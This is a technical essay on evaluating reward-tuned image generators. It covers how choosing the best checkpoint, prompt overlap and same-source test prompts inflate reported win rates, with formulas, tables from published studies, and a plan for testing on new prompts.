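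Every 10 steps, they scored the generator on the task's full test set, which has 2,212 prompts for GenEval and 1,018 for text. They used these scores to find the first checkpoint that reached a target, such as 0.95 on GenEval, and compared methods there. Variety falls as tuning continues, so without equal scores, a method that had learned less would look better at preserving variety. *GDRO* (2026) also compares methods at equal scores. It shows that, at the same text accuracy, the rival method had enlarged and straightened the lettering so much that other parts of the scene disappeared.

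The main results of Passaro and colleagues are for variety and drift from the original generator, neither of which they used to select checkpoints. Luck in the GenEval score should therefore have little effect on these results. The team also measured variety on DrawBench prompts, which played no part in the selection. At a GenEval score of 0.96, their three versions scored 0.193 to 0.225 for variety on GenEval prompts, against 0.174 for the only baseline setting that reached that score. Their advantage was smaller on DrawBench, where they scored 0.221 to 0.240 against the baseline's 0.213.

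The selection matters more for the GenEval scores themselves and for the claims about speed. Suppose a run has levelled off just below the target, and noise gives each checkpoint a 7% chance of crossing it. If the errors are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of ten checkpoints crosses. A method whose scores stay near the target for longer has more chances to cross it by luck than one whose scores rise past it quickly. Passaro and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring all three training runs to reach the target. In this example, all three would do so by luck only about 14% of the time.

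Papers often compare training speed more loosely. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) reports a GenEval score of 0.95 after 1,800 steps, compared with 0.94 after 3,000 steps for one method and 0.94 after 1,700 for another. Chance variation between checkpoints can't easily explain the 1,200-step gap with the first method, but the ranking against the second could depend on which checkpoints each team happened to test.

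Ban and colleagues picked the best of five checkpoints on a set of 1,000 prompts, then reported its results on the same prompts. They did this for every run, including their versions of rival methods, so the rule favours no tuned model over another, though it favours all of them over the untuned generator, which had only one version.

The 1,000 prompts probably shaped the training as well. After the first stage, Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the best checkpoint and designed penalties for the faults they found, such as garbled lettering that the prompt hadn't requested. Those failures were very likely the checkpoint's clear losses on the 1,000-prompt list, which numbered 204. Ban and colleagues then made the final model by averaging the weights of the best checkpoints from the first two stages.

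### Different rules for different methods

A results table is harder to interpret when the checkpoints in its rows were chosen by different rules. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise an aesthetic score. They report their own method after 100 epochs but two competing methods at the "last checkpoint before over-optimization", which the main text doesn't define.

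The rule stops the rival methods early, which lowers their aesthetic scores (6.83 and 7.22, against 8.04 for the new method) but should help their images match the prompt. Even so, their average ImageReward scores at the chosen checkpoints are 0.27 and 0.19, against 0.90 for the untuned generator. By that measure, over-optimisation had already begun. Lee and colleagues also publish the full training curves, which are better evidence than the table because they don't depend on the stopping point.

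A lead over rival methods can be more convincing when the rivals' checkpoints, rather than the paper's own, are chosen by evaluation score. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026), a study of language models, reports its own method after a fixed 200 updates. For two of the rivals, it reports the checkpoints that did best on the evaluation questions. Any luck from that choice makes those two rivals look stronger, so it can't explain a lead over them.

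### How much the best of several is overstated

Suppose a developer compares *K* checkpoints with the untuned generator on *n* prompts, with one comparison per prompt. When the true win rate is close to 50%, the standard error of each measured win rate is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

For 500 prompts, the standard error *σ* of a win rate near 50% is 2.2 percentage points. Even if all *K* checkpoints are equally good, their measured win rates will differ, and the developer will pick the one with the largest positive error. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, that error averages *m_K σ*, where *m_K* is the average highest value among *K* random draws from a standard normal distribution.

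For 20 checkpoints, *m_K* is 1.87, and 1.87 × 2.24 is 4.2 points. So a developer whose 20 checkpoints were all as good as the untuned generator would report a win rate of about 54% on average.

In practice the errors aren't independent, because every checkpoint faces the same prompts and usually the same baseline images. If the list happens to suit the tuned generator, all the checkpoints benefit. This shared error can't affect which of them wins, so only the remaining error contributes to the bias. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two checkpoints, then

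$$\text{bias} = m_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the bias in the example falls from 4.2 percentage points to 1.9. The table gives the bias in other cases, first with independent errors and then with a correlation of 0.8.

| Prompts | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.1 or 1.8 | 6.6 or 3.0 | 8.9 or 4.0 |
| 500 | 2.6 or 1.2 | 4.2 or 1.9 | 5.6 or 2.5 |
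| 1,000 | 1.8 or 0.8 | 3.0 or 1.3 | 4.0 or 1.8 |
| 1,632 | 1.4 or 0.6 | 2.3 or 1.0 | 3.1 or 1.4 |

The number of prompts affects the bias more than the number of checkpoints does. Increasing the checkpoints from 20 to 100 raises the bias by about a third, while cutting the prompts from 1,000 to 200 more than doubles it.

An evaluator who has the result for each prompt can calculate the correlation between checkpoints directly. At a win rate near 50%, a correlation of 0.8 means that two checkpoints get the same verdict on 90% of the prompts. Published figures suggest that the correlation varies a lot. Ban and colleagues found that the best checkpoint from their first stage clearly lost on 204 prompts and the best from their second stage on 234, with only 92 prompts in common. The correlation between these losses is about 0.26. The two checkpoints came from separate runs with different rewards,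 and checkpoints from a single run would probably agree more.

Results can be much more closely correlated when only one setting changes slightly. *PG-MAP* (2026), which changes how a generator makes images without retraining it, reports that the PickScore win rate on 200 prompts varied by about 2 points between values of one setting. On 1,632 prompts, it varied by 1 point or less between four values. If the first test also compared four equally good values, independent errors would have spread the win rates over about 7 points. The spread of about 2 points therefore implies a correlation above 0.9, though this is a rough estimate from one experiment.

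### When the checkpoints really differ

Equally good checkpoints are the worst case. If one checkpoint is far better than the others, it will win without needing luck. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the errors that the checkpoints don't share, and *τ* the standard deviation of their true win rates. The average luck in the winner's score is then

$$m_K\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}$$

With 20 checkpoints, 500 prompts and a correlation of 0.8, *s* is 1 point. If *τ* is 2 points, the winner's score is overstated by 0.8 points instead of 1.9. The winner is truly about 3.3 points better than the average checkpoint, so choosing it is worthwhile, and the developer only needs to measure its final score on other prompts.

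In Ban and colleagues' paper, luck in choosing the best of five checkpoints on 1,000 prompts would add at most about 1.8 points on average. Including rival and trial recipes, the paper compares more than 40 checkpoints of FLUX.2-dev, which raises the limit to about 3.5 points. The real limit is lower because those recipes differed greatly in quality. Luck in the selection therefore can't account for most of the final model's 16-point lead over an even result.

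The other evidence in the paper supports this. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the AI judge that chose the checkpoints, gave the final model a win rate of 66.0%, while a second judge, GPT-5.4, gave it 57.2%. That difference is too large to be mainly selection luck and probably reflects the judges' different preferences. Live Arena votes, which came after the selection, imply win rates of about 58% for the first-stage FLUX.2-dev model and 60% for the final one, compared with 64% and 66% from Gemini. Gemini's rates are about six points higher than the voters', but both show an improvement of about two points between the two models.

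*Unlocking Few-Step Diffusion for Faithful Previews* (2026) reports four attempts to retrain a network that predicts which of eight random starting points will give the best image. The best of the four runs beat the original network by 0.0054 in ImageReward on 512 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.051. The paper rightly treats this as no improvement and keeps the original network. The lead was less than a quarter of its standard error, so it was not evidence of improvement even without a correction for choosing the best of four runs.

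### Separating prompt, seed and rater noise

The luck in a winning checkpoint's score comes from several sources, and they don't all carry over to a later test. For checkpoint *k*, the result of one comparison is roughly

$$d = \mu_k + a + b + c$$

Here *μ_k* is the checkpoint's true average result. The term *a* is how much better or worse than average it does on this particular prompt, *b* is the effect of the random seeds that produced the images, and *c* is the effect of the person who judged them. With *n* prompts, *m* image pairs per prompt and *r* raters per pair, the variance of the average is

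$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{mr}\right)$$

Extra images reduce seed noise and extra raters reduce rater noise, but only extra prompts reduce prompt noise. The formula assumes that different people judge different pairs. If the same few people judge every pair, their shared tastes don't average out.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) collected 1,500 human judgements, about 300 for each of five comparisons, but every comparison used the same 100 prompts with one image per model. The number of votes can therefore make the results look more precise than they are, because votes on the same pair of images may not be independent. Near a 50% win rate, the standard error is between 2.9 points, which assumes that all 300 votes are independent, and 5 points, which assumes that the raters of each pair always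 agree, leaving only 100 separate results.

Many studies give both generators the same seed, so that they start from the same random noise. This makes the comparison more precise, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with other seeds. *Training-Free Hidden-State Refinement for Flow-Matching Image Generators* (2026) notes this limitation of its own tests, which use one image per prompt and the same seed throughout. The paper therefore reports no confidence intervals and makes no claims of statistical significance.

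Generating several images per prompt reduces seed noise, but the meaning of the win rate depends on how a study combines them. Tamboli and colleagues generate five images per prompt and, for each metric, compare the image from each model that scores highest on that metric. Wu, Ruan and colleagues also generate five, but compare the image from each model whose PickScore is the median.

Suppose the tuned generator's images score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average for a given prompt, and both generators vary equally between seeds. The tuned one would win about 58% of comparisons between single images, 62% between the best of five images from each generator, and 65% between the median-scoring images of each five. All three figures are valid, but the 58% is the one that applies to a person who generates one image. Comparing the best of five also favours whichever generator varies more,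 which may penalise reward tuning if it has reduced variety.

### What carries over to human votes

If a reward model chooses the checkpoint and people later judge new images, much of the luck in that choice doesn't carry over to the human result. Luck with the seeds affected only the old images. Some of the luck with the prompts affected only the reward model's scores, for example if it scores blue skies too highly and the list has many landscapes. The choice can inflate the human result only if the checkpoint has an advantage on these particular prompts that raises both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

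In the earlier example, choosing the best of 20 checkpoints on 500 prompts inflated the reward model's win rate by 1.9 points. Suppose, using invented shares, that half the variance behind this inflation came from prompts and half from seeds, and that half of the reward model's prompt-specific advantage also appears in human judgments.

| Later test of the chosen checkpoint | Inflation left |
|---|---|
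| Same prompts, same images, same reward model | 1.9 points |
| Same prompts, new images, same reward model | 0.9 points |
| Same prompts, new images, human votes | 0.5 points |
| New prompts | 0 |

In general, the inflation of the human result is

$$m_K\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h,e)}{\operatorname{SD}(e)}$$

where *e* is a checkpoint's own error in the reward model's test and *h* is its error in the human test. If people vote on the images that the reward model has already scored, the errors also share some seed luck, and more of the inflation survives. An evaluator should therefore check whether the human study used new seeds as well as whether it used new prompts.

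Reward hacking can lower the human win rate instead of inflating it, because a developer who chooses a checkpoint by its reward score may pick one that people like less than an earlier one.

### When a whole field reuses the same prompts

A developer who tests only one checkpoint can still benefit from choices other people made using the same prompts. Fu and colleagues, Tamboli and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all use prompts from Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 and PartiPrompts. So do *ToPO*, *Arena as Offline Reward*, *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) and *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025). Researchers tend to build on methods that did well on these prompts and abandon those that didn't, so the field is selecting methods by their results on them.

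The best-of-*K* formula assumes that the candidates were fixed before anyone saw a score. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) studies what happens when analysts use earlier results to decide what to try next. The worst error can then grow with the square root of *K*, rather than the square root of log *K* as it does with fixed candidates.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions that shows how selecting submissions by their scores can inflate the final score. A competitor submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On 500 questions, the best of 100 random submissions would score about 56%, but the combination would score about 60%. Neither would beat guessing on new questions. The paper proposes a leaderboard that updates a competitor's score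 only when a submission beats their previous best by a clear margin.

Averaging the weights of checkpoints that did well on the same prompts somewhat resembles the attack, although image developers don't submit random answers. Ban and colleagues averaged checkpoints this way for their final model. The improvement seems real, because the averaged model also gained 12 Elo points over the first-stage model in live votes.

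The best-known test of whether reusing test sets misleads researchers in practice had a more reassuring result. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for years to compare models. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet sets, but the models stayed in nearly the same order.

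Each point that newer models gained on the old test images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, those gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that reuse of the old test explained little of the drop.

This suggests that the order of reward-tuning methods may be more reliable than the size of their gains, but the comparison with ImageNet has limits. The old ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so its standard errors are a tenth of those for a 500-prompt suite at the same accuracy. Many of the differences between tuning methods are also small. When Fu and colleagues added their change to a method called DSPO, the new version had an average win rate of 51.95% over plain DSPO across five scorers. Their percentages are multiples of 0.125%,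 which fits 800 comparisons. If those comparisons are independent, each scorer's win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so an order based on gaps of that size could easily change on a new prompt list.

Researchers reuse scorers as well as prompts. Hu and colleagues picked their training images by average rank across PickScore, HPS v2, CLIP, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, then reported results on the same five. People have checked ImageNet's labels, and no ImageNet model was trained to exploit a scorer's mistakes. Repeating the ImageNet experiment for image generators would therefore require new prompts, new human votes and the released checkpoints of older methods.

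## Estimating how much a human-preference gain is inflated

Estimating how much prompt overlap inflates a reported win rate requires both the share of test prompts that also appear in the training data and how much better the tuned generator does on those prompts than on new ones. A 5% overlap, for example, inflates the win rate only if the generator does better on the familiar prompts. Text matching gives a reasonable estimate of the share, but few studies contain the human votes needed to measure the difference in performance.

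### From an overlap share to an inflated win rate

Let *w* be the share of test prompts that overlap with the training data, *A* the human win rate on those prompts, and *B* the win rate on new prompts from the population the claim is about. If the rest of the test list represents that population, the reported win rate is *W* = *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*. Subtracting *B* gives the inflation:

$$I = W - B = w\,(A - B)$$

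Suppose a tuned generator wins 80% of comparisons on prompts it has seen and 65% on new ones. With a 5% overlap, the reported win rate is 65.75%, or 0.75 points too high. With a 45% overlap, which is the upper estimate for the human test in the first HPS study, the reported win rate is 71.75%, or 6.75 points too high.

The 80% is an assumption, and a reader seldom knows the real figure. But *A* can't be more than 100%, which puts a ceiling on the inflation:

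$$I \le \frac{w\,(1 - W)}{1 - w}$$

A small literal overlap cannot explain a large gain. If a paper reports a 70% win rate and 5% of its test prompts overlap, the inflation is at most 1.6 points, even if the generator wins on every overlapping prompt. With a 45% overlap, the inflation could be as much as 24.5 points, enough to turn a clear win into a loss.

Anyone who has the result for each prompt can skip the formula and recalculate the win rate without the overlapping prompts. The drop is the estimated inflation. In a 500-prompt test with 5% overlap, only 25 prompts overlap, so the win rate on them has a standard error of about 8 points. The inflation estimate has a standard error of only about 0.4 points, because the formula multiplies the uncertain advantage on those prompts by 5%.

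Near-duplicates need their own term, since the advantage on a paraphrase is probably smaller than on an exact copy. If 2% of the prompts are exact copies with a 15-point advantage and 10% are near-duplicates with a 6-point advantage, the inflation is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 points.

### When the whole list comes from the training source

For same-source overlap, *w* can be 100%. The inflation is then the full difference *A* − *B*, so a modest advantage across the whole list can inflate the result more than a large advantage on a few copied prompts. For example, if a generator does 5 points better on one community's prompts than on other people's, a claim about those other people is inflated by 5 points. Deleting the familiar prompts would leave none, so the evaluator has to estimate *B* from a different list.

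The way reward tuning works gives some reason to expect an advantage. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, an early method for tuning image generators by reinforcement learning, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\big[\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[r(x,z)] - \beta\,D(z)\big]$$

where *z* is a tuning prompt, *x* an image the generator makes for it and *r* the reward model's score. *D* measures how far the generator has moved from its original behaviour on that prompt, and *α* and *β* set the balance between the two terms. Both terms are averages over the tuning prompts. Training doesn't directly reward improvement on any other prompt, or penalise damage there. Improvement elsewhere is a side effect of using the same network weights for every prompt, and the size of that side effect is an empirical question.

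### Human votes in the ReFL study

The best human evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on DiffusionDB prompts with their own method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL). People ranked images from the ReFL version, the untuned generator and five other tuned versions on the 466 DiffusionDB prompts and the 90 designed MT Bench prompts. The table gives each version's win rate over the untuned generator.

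| Tuned version | DiffusionDB | MT Bench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.79% | 58.49% | 0.30 |
| Dataset filtering | 55.17% | 51.72% | 3.45 |
| RAFT, first round | 49.86% | 42.31% | 7.55 |
| RAFT, second round | 30.85% | 33.02% | −2.17 |
| RAFT, third round | 20.97% | 26.19% | −5.22 |
| Reward weighting | 39.52% | 43.33% | −3.81 |

Three of the differences are positive and three are negative, and their average is almost exactly zero. If testing on the tuning source reliably inflated human win rates, most of them would be positive. ReFL kept nearly all of its lead on the designed prompts. Xu and colleagues also used DiffusionDB prompts for their versions of dataset filtering and reward weighting, so a different source of tuning prompts can't explain why those two methods moved in opposite directions.

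But the study is too small to rule out substantial inflation. The seven models' published win counts add up to 7,784 on DiffusionDB and 4,231 on MT Bench. Each of the 21 pairs of models therefore had about 371 decided comparisons on the 466 DiffusionDB prompts and about 201 on the 90 MT Bench prompts. Several people must have ranked the images for many of the MT Bench prompts, and their votes on the same images aren't independent.

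The standard error of the difference between the two win rates is 4.4 points if every vote is independent, and about 5.9 if each MT Bench prompt counts only once. The 95% interval for ReFL's 0.3-point difference runs from about −8 to 9 points in the first case and from −11 to 12 in the second. The votes are compatible with no inflation, but also with 8 points, nearly all of ReFL's 8.8-point lead over an even result. More DiffusionDB prompts would narrow these intervals only slightly, because even with an unlimited number of them, the 90 MT Bench prompts would leave a margin of 7 to 10 points either way.

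### A comparison with untuned images

A second experiment by Xu and colleagues helps separate the effect of tuning from the difficulty of the prompts. They generated 64 images per prompt with the untuned generator and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Selection doesn't change the generator, so the generator can't have adapted to DiffusionDB prompts. If selection helps more on one list than the other, the difference must come from the prompts or the reward model. They tried both selection and ReFL tuning with three reward models. The last two columns give the gain in average ImageReward score over the untuned generator.

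| Reward model and method | Human win rate, DiffusionDB | Human win rate, MT Bench | Score gain, DiffusionDB | Score gain, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, tuning | 58.38% | 58.67% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| ImageReward, selection | 73.33% | 74.42% | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| PickScore, tuning | 56.91% | 55.09% | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| PickScore, selection | 72.16% | 72.73% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| HPS v1, tuning | 52.86% | 52.86% | 0.37 | 0.28 |
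| HPS v1, selection | 67.24% | 69.15% | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The score gains from tuning look inflated. When ImageReward was the training reward, the gain from tuning was 41% smaller on MT Bench than on DiffusionDB prompts, while the gain from selection was less than 1% smaller. With PickScore and HPS v1, the gains from tuning were 14% and 24% smaller, compared with 4% and 6% for selection. Tuning on DiffusionDB prompts seems to have raised scores on DiffusionDB test prompts by more than the difficulty of the test prompts can explain.

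People's votes show much less of this. The win rate of the generator tuned with ImageReward was slightly higher on MT Bench. Relative to selection, the tuned generators did worse on MT Bench by 0.8 points with ImageReward, 2.4 with PickScore and 1.9 with HPS v1. All three differences are in the direction inflation would produce, but they are well within the noise, since the gap for a single tuned generator already has a standard error of about 5 points.

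One plausible explanation is that tuning taught the generator to exploit ImageReward's errors on DiffusionDB-style prompts, which raised the score without making the images look better. If so, a gap in reward scores could overstate how much a human win rate is inflated. The human study may also have been too small to detect a real drop.

### Reward scores on three suites

Several recent studies tuned generators on Pick-a-Pic and evaluated them on the Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2 test prompts and on PartiPrompts. None of those discussed here reports human votes separately for each prompt set. *FestDPO* comes closest, but it combines its human ratings across all three.

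The next table therefore contains only reward-score results. Each figure is the share of images that scored higher than the untuned generator's, averaged over PickScore, HPS v2, CLIP, ImageReward and an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt. "Modified" Diffusion-DPO also updates the reference copy of the generator that limits how far tuning can go. Diff.-NPO trains the generator against its own earlier versions.

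| Study | Generator and method | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | PartiPrompts | Pick-a-Pic minus PartiPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* | Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 69.4% | 70.5% | 64.9% | 4.5 |
| Same | Stable Diffusion 1.5, modified | 78.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 0.6 |
| Same | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 65.1% | 63.5% | 62.9% | 2.2 |
| Same | SDXL, DSPO | 64.6% | 65.5% | 65.3% | −0.7 |
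| Same | SDXL, modified | 69.3% | 66.7% | 68.9% | 0.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diff.-NPO | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.6% | 5.9 |
| Same | SDXL, online Diffusion-DPO | 74.2% | 75.2% | 72.0% | 2.2 |
| Same | SDXL, Diff.-NPO | 77.7% | 77.3% | 77.0% | 0.7 |

Most of the models did better on Pick-a-Pic than on PartiPrompts, but the gap varies widely. It is often 4 to 6 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and no more than about 2 for SDXL. The gap also depends on the scorer. In the first study, nine tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average gap of 8.5 points with PickScore but only 2.0 to 4.0 points with each of the other four scorers. PickScore was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic, so its larger gap may partly reflect the scorer's training on such prompts, not just the generator's.

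Averaging the scorers can also hide large changes in opposite directions. The SDXL version of Diff.-NPO rose from 75.0% on Pick-a-Pic to 85.0% on PartiPrompts on the aesthetic score, but fell from 55.1% to 45.8% on CLIP. As measured by CLIP, the tuned generator followed PartiPrompts less well than untuned SDXL did. Leaving out the aesthetic score widens the model's average gap between the two prompt sets from 0.7 to 3.3 points.

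### Why a smaller gain isn't proof of inflation

Win rates can differ between test suites for reasons unrelated to training data. Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSD, a collection of captioned images made by DALL·E 3. HPSD has no known link to HPD v2, yet all five versions had PickScore win rates 6 to 9 points higher on the HPD v2 test than on PartiPrompts. If a model tuned on HPD v2 showed the same gap, a reader could easily mistake it for the effect of overlap.

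The aesthetic win rate in the Diff.-NPO study may have been higher on PartiPrompts than on Pick-a-Pic prompts partly because there was more room for improvement. Untuned SDXL's images had an average aesthetic score of 5.74 on PartiPrompts and 6.07 on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

The style of the prompts could have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues found that their annotators generally rated images higher when phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed" made up more of the prompt. With such phrases, hobbyists already request some of the polish that tuning supplies. Images from plainly worded prompts may therefore improve more with tuning, which could hide real inflation on the hobbyists' prompts.

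Differences between win rates also shrink as the rates approach 100%. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, the PickScore win rate of Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 80.4% on Pick-a-Pic and 71.5% on PartiPrompts, a gap of 8.9 points. The modified version's win rates were 90.0% and 84.3%, a gap of only 5.7 points. But both versions' odds of winning were between 1.6 and 1.7 times as high on Pick-a-Pic as on PartiPrompts, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that the modified version depends less on the source of the prompts. When win rates are this high, it is better to compare odds as well as percentage points.

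### Subtracting the gap of a model tuned on something else

A control can remove much of this ambiguity. The evaluator tests a second model on the same two suites, ideally one tuned by the same method on prompts from elsewhere. If PartiPrompts are simply harder to improve on, the control should show a gap too. The estimate of same-source inflation is the difference between the gaps:

$$\hat I = (A_{\text{tuned}} - B_{\text{tuned}}) - (A_{\text{control}} - B_{\text{control}})$$

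Here *A* is the win rate on the suspect source and *B* the win rate on the outside suite. Suppose a model tuned on Pick-a-Pic wins 75% on Pick-a-Pic prompts and 67% on PartiPrompts, while the control wins 72% and 69%. The tuned model's gap is 8 points and the control's is 3, so the estimated inflation is 8 − 3 = 5 points.

Xian and colleagues report nearly the right data for this estimate. Their two methods, TDPO and TKTO, train a generator to associate an image with its true caption instead of one that a language model has altered, for example by changing "inside" to "outside". They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method on HPSD and, separately, on the captions and preferred images from Pick-a-Pic. The table gives each tuned model's win rate on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts minus its win rate on PartiPrompts.

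| Method and scorer | Gap, tuned on HPSD | Gap, tuned on Pick-a-Pic | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO, PickScore | 0.57 | 3.48 | 2.91 |
| TDPO, HPS v2 | −0.99 | 5.92 | 6.91 |
| TDPO, ImageReward | 3.85 | 8.05 | 4.20 |
| TDPO, CLIP | −1.25 | 5.54 | 6.79 |
| TKTO, PickScore | 0.78 | 9.35 | 8.57 |
| TKTO, HPS v2 | 0.17 | 2.52 | 2.35 |
| TKTO, ImageReward | 2.89 | 6.25 | 3.36 |
| TKTO, CLIP | 1.29 | 4.17 | 2.88 |

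All eight estimates are positive, and they average 4.7 points. That is fairly good evidence of same-source inflation in reward-score win rates, at least for this generator. The evidence doesn't depend on PickScore's connection to Pick-a-Pic, because CLIP, which had no preference training, gives a similar result. But the standard errors are as large as 3 points, and the eight estimates aren't independent, since they come from four models tested on the same prompts.

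The models also differed in more than their training source. HPSD's images came from a much stronger generator than most of Pick-a-Pic's, and the HPSD versions first went through a long stage of ordinary training on those images. These differences may have helped more on PartiPrompts than on Pick-a-Pic, which would make the inflation look larger than it is. A better control would use the same generator to make the training images for both sets of prompts.

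The win rates behind the gaps show that, by PickScore, tuning on Pick-a-Pic gave no special advantage on Pick-a-Pic's own test prompts, but the improvement carried over less well to PartiPrompts. On Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, the TDPO version tuned on Pick-a-Pic had a win rate of 70.6%, against 75.2% for the version tuned on HPSD. On PartiPrompts, the rates were 67.1% and 74.6%. TKTO's two versions were almost level on Pick-a-Pic, but the one tuned on Pick-a-Pic was 8.4 points behind on PartiPrompts.

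The CLIP results differ. On Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, the versions tuned on Pick-a-Pic had higher CLIP win rates than those tuned on HPSD, at 62.6% against 56.0% for TDPO and 63.8% against 58.6% for TKTO. On PartiPrompts, the two TDPO versions were level and the TKTO version tuned on Pick-a-Pic was 2.3 points ahead. Here the gap comes from an extra gain on Pick-a-Pic's own prompts, not from a weaker result elsewhere. In either case, a figure could be accurate for Pick-a-Pic's users but misleading about people in general.

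Other published results are weaker controls. Xian and colleagues also list four methods trained on Pick-a-Pic, with numbers copied from the DSPO paper. Their PickScore gaps are large, at 5.9 to 10.4 points, but three of the four had higher HPS v2 win rates on PartiPrompts than on Pick-a-Pic. Differences in how the two teams generated and scored images could explain some of this, so an evaluator should run the tuned model and the control in the same test.

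### The case for testing on the same source

A developer accused of inflation can reasonably reply that image comparisons have no answer key to leak, because people judge new images that didn't exist when the preference dataset was made. The generator is also never given anyone's choices on the test prompts. And if it is meant to serve people who write this sort of prompt, tuning is supposed to make it better at such prompts.

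Keeping people's choices out of the training data rules out the kind of leak that occurs when an image classifier trains on the labels of its test images, but it doesn't prevent an advantage that comes from familiar subjects and wording. The gain doesn't seem to depend much on knowing those choices. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* measured whether tuned generators could tell which image users had preferred in 5,000 new pairs from Pick-a-Pic's validation set. Four of the five models tested were right between 48% and 51% of the time, no better than guessing, yet they had average reward-score win rates of 67% to 77% on the test prompts. The HPSD versions that Xian and colleagues tuned used no human preferences, and the TDPO version still had a PickScore win rate of 75% on Pick-a-Pic.

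The reply is also weaker when the tuning prompts include exact copies of test prompts. A method like that of Fan and colleagues can then reinforce high-scoring images for a test prompt, even if no one has ever chosen between images for that prompt.

The argument about users is the stronger part of the reply, and it fits into the formula. Suppose a share *v* of the prompts in the target population resemble the training source, and a share *w* of the test prompts do. The inflation is then

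$$I = (w - v)\,(A - B)$$

If the claim is only about the source community, *v* and *w* are both 100% and there is no same-source inflation, however large the gap with PartiPrompts. If the claim is about people who have never used a hobbyist image generator, *v* may be close to zero and the whole gap counts as inflation. A commercial service could easily fall in between. If 30% of its prompts resemble Pick-a-Pic's and the generator's gain is 5 points larger on those than on the rest, a test using only Pick-a-Pic prompts overstates the gain by 3.5 points.

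Xu and colleagues chose DiffusionDB because they wanted prompts that represent how people really use image generators. But they acknowledge in their limitations that it is biased, because real uses go far beyond "trying strange prompts".

Even when a claim covers only one community, the test prompts should come from users who are absent from the training data. A new member may write about other subjects and have different tastes, and Pick-a-Pic's standard split by prompt can't be used to measure how much less that person would gain.

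## Designing an evaluation with new prompts

A fair test of a reward-tuned generator needs prompts that were not used for training or selection, and a plan that the developer fixes before seeing any results. Suppose a company has tuned a generator on Pick-a-Pic v2 and wants to offer it to an online print shop's customers for designing cards and posters. The company wants to know how often these customers would prefer the tuned generator's images to the untuned one's.

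### Choosing whose prompts to collect

The company should first write down the population its claim is about, here the print shop's customers. This determines who should supply the prompts and who should judge the images. It should then finalize all the training data, including the reward model's, before asking anyone for test prompts. That way the training data can't contain copies of the test prompts, though a customer may happen to type the same request as an earlier Pick-a-Pic user. Pick-a-Pic's user IDs are anonymous, so the company can't look customers up, but it can ask whether they ever used Pick-a-Pic and leave out those who did.

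Taking one prompt from each customer is best, because prompts by the same customer tend to share subjects and tastes. If 150 customers supply ten prompts each, and results for the same customer have a correlation of only 0.05, the 1,500 prompts give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

The company could instead write the prompts itself. Designed prompts are quick to produce, raise no privacy problems and can cover rare but difficult requests, such as a card with a long line of text. But the average score on them reflects a mix of requests that no group of users makes. Captions of existing pictures have a similar weakness. Real prompts suit the main test here, and a designed list could be a second test of particular abilities.

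Prompts from one source are enough for a claim about one shop, but a claim about people in general needs prompts from several unrelated sources, such as schoolteachers and small businesses. Each source needs enough prompts to estimate its own win rate. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. That is precise enough to detect a source where the gain disappeared, but not one where it was slightly smaller.

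### Removing matches and freezing the lists

Next, the company compares the new prompts with every training list, by exact text, shared word sequences and meaning. Training may already be over, so the company removes any matches from the test. Common requests such as "happy birthday with balloons" are the most likely to match, so removing matches makes the test less typical of what customers ask for. If many prompts match, the company can collect votes on them separately and report a second win rate that includes them.

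The company then splits the remaining prompts at random into a development list and a final list. It can use the development list as often as it likes to compare checkpoints or adjust settings. It must not generate any images from the final list until it has finished the model.

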